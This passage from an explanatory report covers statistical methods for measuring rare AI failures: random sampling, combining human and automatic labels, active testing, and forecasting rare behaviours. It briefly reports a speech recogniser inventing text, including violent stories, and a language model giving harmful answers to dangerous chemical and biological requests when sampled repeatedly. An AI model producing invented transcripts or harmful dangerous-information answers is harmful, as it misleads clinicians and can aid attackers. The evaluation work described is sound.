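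Probes show what a model falls back on, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. To estimate that, a tester has to multiply the rate found in the probes by the share of ordinary inputs that are of the same kind. If a speech recogniser writes text for 40% of silent clips, and 0.5% of a hospital's clips are silent, then silence leads to invented text in 0.2% of the hospital's clips.

Probes can also help define the risky group for stratified sampling. Checkers can collect the phrases a recogniser produces for silence and read more of the real transcripts containing them. But this method would have found few of the violent stories in the AphasiaBank interviews, because those stories continued what the speaker had just said.

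Probes, risky groups and disagreement all direct people to outputs where someone already expects failures. To find unforeseen failures, checkers should spend part of their time on outputs drawn at random from the full set. A random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including a failure that affects 1% of outputs, but only a 10% chance of including one that affects one output in 1,000. Checking 100 outputs a week for 30 weeks gives 3,000 checks, and if none of them finds a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate.

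That calculation works only if the system stays the same. An update probably removed most of Whisper's hallucinations on the AphasiaBank segments, but updates can also introduce new failures, so old checks lose their value whenever the model changes.

### Combining human and automatic labels

An automatic judge can label every output, but some of its labels are wrong. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 compared pairs of chatbot answers, and its preference matched the human one 68.34% of the time.

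Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label. People check a random sample, and the automatic labels then correct for any way in which the sample differs from the whole:

estimate = human rate in the sample + b × (automatic rate overall − automatic rate in the sample)

The number b sets the strength of the correction. Suppose people find 0.6% of a sample harmful. The automatic checker flags 1.4% of the sample but 1.0% of all outputs, so the sample probably contains a larger share of harmful outputs than the full set does. With b = 0.35, the estimate falls to 0.6 + 0.35 × (1.0 − 1.4) = 0.46%.

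For rare failures, choosing b badly can make the estimate worse. Take a checker that flags 100 of every 10,000 outputs. Of the 45 outputs that are truly harmful, it catches 35 and misses ten, and it raises 65 false alarms. With 1,000 human checks, the standard errors are:

| Use of the checker's flags | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Full correction, b = 1 | 0.27 |
| Best correction, b = 0.35 | 0.18 |
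| No correction, but people read 132 flagged outputs and 868 others | 0.11 |

Full correction hurts because the checker makes more errors (75) than there are harmful outputs (45). *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes PPI++, a refinement that uses the data to set the strength of the correction. The paper also notes that most work of this kind assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, so anyone who uses those results to choose which outputs to check next needs a different version.

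In this example, the flags are most useful for deciding which outputs people read. Liu and colleagues found something similar on real data. They sorted outputs into ten groups by automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. After that, the best correction reduced the squared error by only another 1.0–5.3%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

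The figure of 0.11 needs a caveat because the 868 unflagged outputs contain fewer than one harmful output on average, and about 42% of the time they contain none. When they contain none, the usual formula treats that group's rate as exactly zero and makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Other adaptive plans can also produce overconfident estimates. When Liu and colleagues used a pilot to set their sampling, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

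Active testing sets a separate sampling probability for each output. A model that needs less compute than the target model predicts which of the target's outputs are likely to be wrong. People label mostly those outputs, and weighting the results corrects for the oversampling. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, report that this typically reduced the estimation error by 25–50% compared with random sampling, even when the predicting model was one-tenth the size of the target.

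It failed on one dataset of film-review sentences, and the researchers traced the failure to wrong labels. A plausible reason is that a mislabelled sentence looks easy, so it is rarely sampled but counts heavily when it is.

### Failures too rare to sample

If a model fails once in 100,000 tries, estimating that rate to within about a tenth of its value would take ten million random runs, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reduced the number of runs by exploiting structure in the errors. They took school maths problems, made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and looked at which versions three small models got wrong.

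In three examples, a single value accounted for 81–86% of a model's failures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, often failed at a simple multiplication when two sevenths of the golf balls in a problem were blue. The researchers sampled some versions, shifted the sampling towards values that had caused failures, and repeated this several times. Each result then gets the weight

probability under ordinary sampling / probability under the shifted sampling

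If the shifted sampling chooses "two sevenths" five times as often as ordinary sampling does, each failure with that value counts as a fifth of a failure. The researchers also mix in ordinary random draws, which limits how much any one result can count. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, no result can count as more than ten results.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It also distinguished between models that a normal test could not tell apart. On one problem, two models that were both over 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

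The method depends on a program that can grade every answer. The researchers left out cases where failures were too rare to observe, and they counted a failure only when most of the repeated answers to a question were wrong, which filters out scattered errors. The gain was smaller with less filtering. For one model, it was 16-fold with 16 answers per question but less than fourfold with four.

Other methods look for rare outputs to a single input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal state so that harmful answers become more likely, then reweight the results to fit the original model. This needs 10–20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling. Rare harmful answers are easy to miss. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 dangerous requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a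 harmful answer. After 10,000 random answers to each, 74% had produced at least one. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and devote more of the sampling to unfinished outputs that look likely to go wrong.

Developers may also want to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability, however small, that each test question triggers a given behaviour. They find that the highest of these probabilities, p, grows with the number of questions, n, so that −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n.

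Suppose that the worst question in 100 triggers the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. If the line holds, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of questions | Probability for the worst question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵ ≈ 0.6% |
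| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ ≈ 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This accuracy is enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to choose between two similar systems.

The line depends on only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual questions can change its slope. The forecast also depends on people using the system in the same way as it was tested. A speech recogniser tested on clear studio speech could have a very favourable forecast and still output words that nobody said when it is used on a noisy hospital ward.
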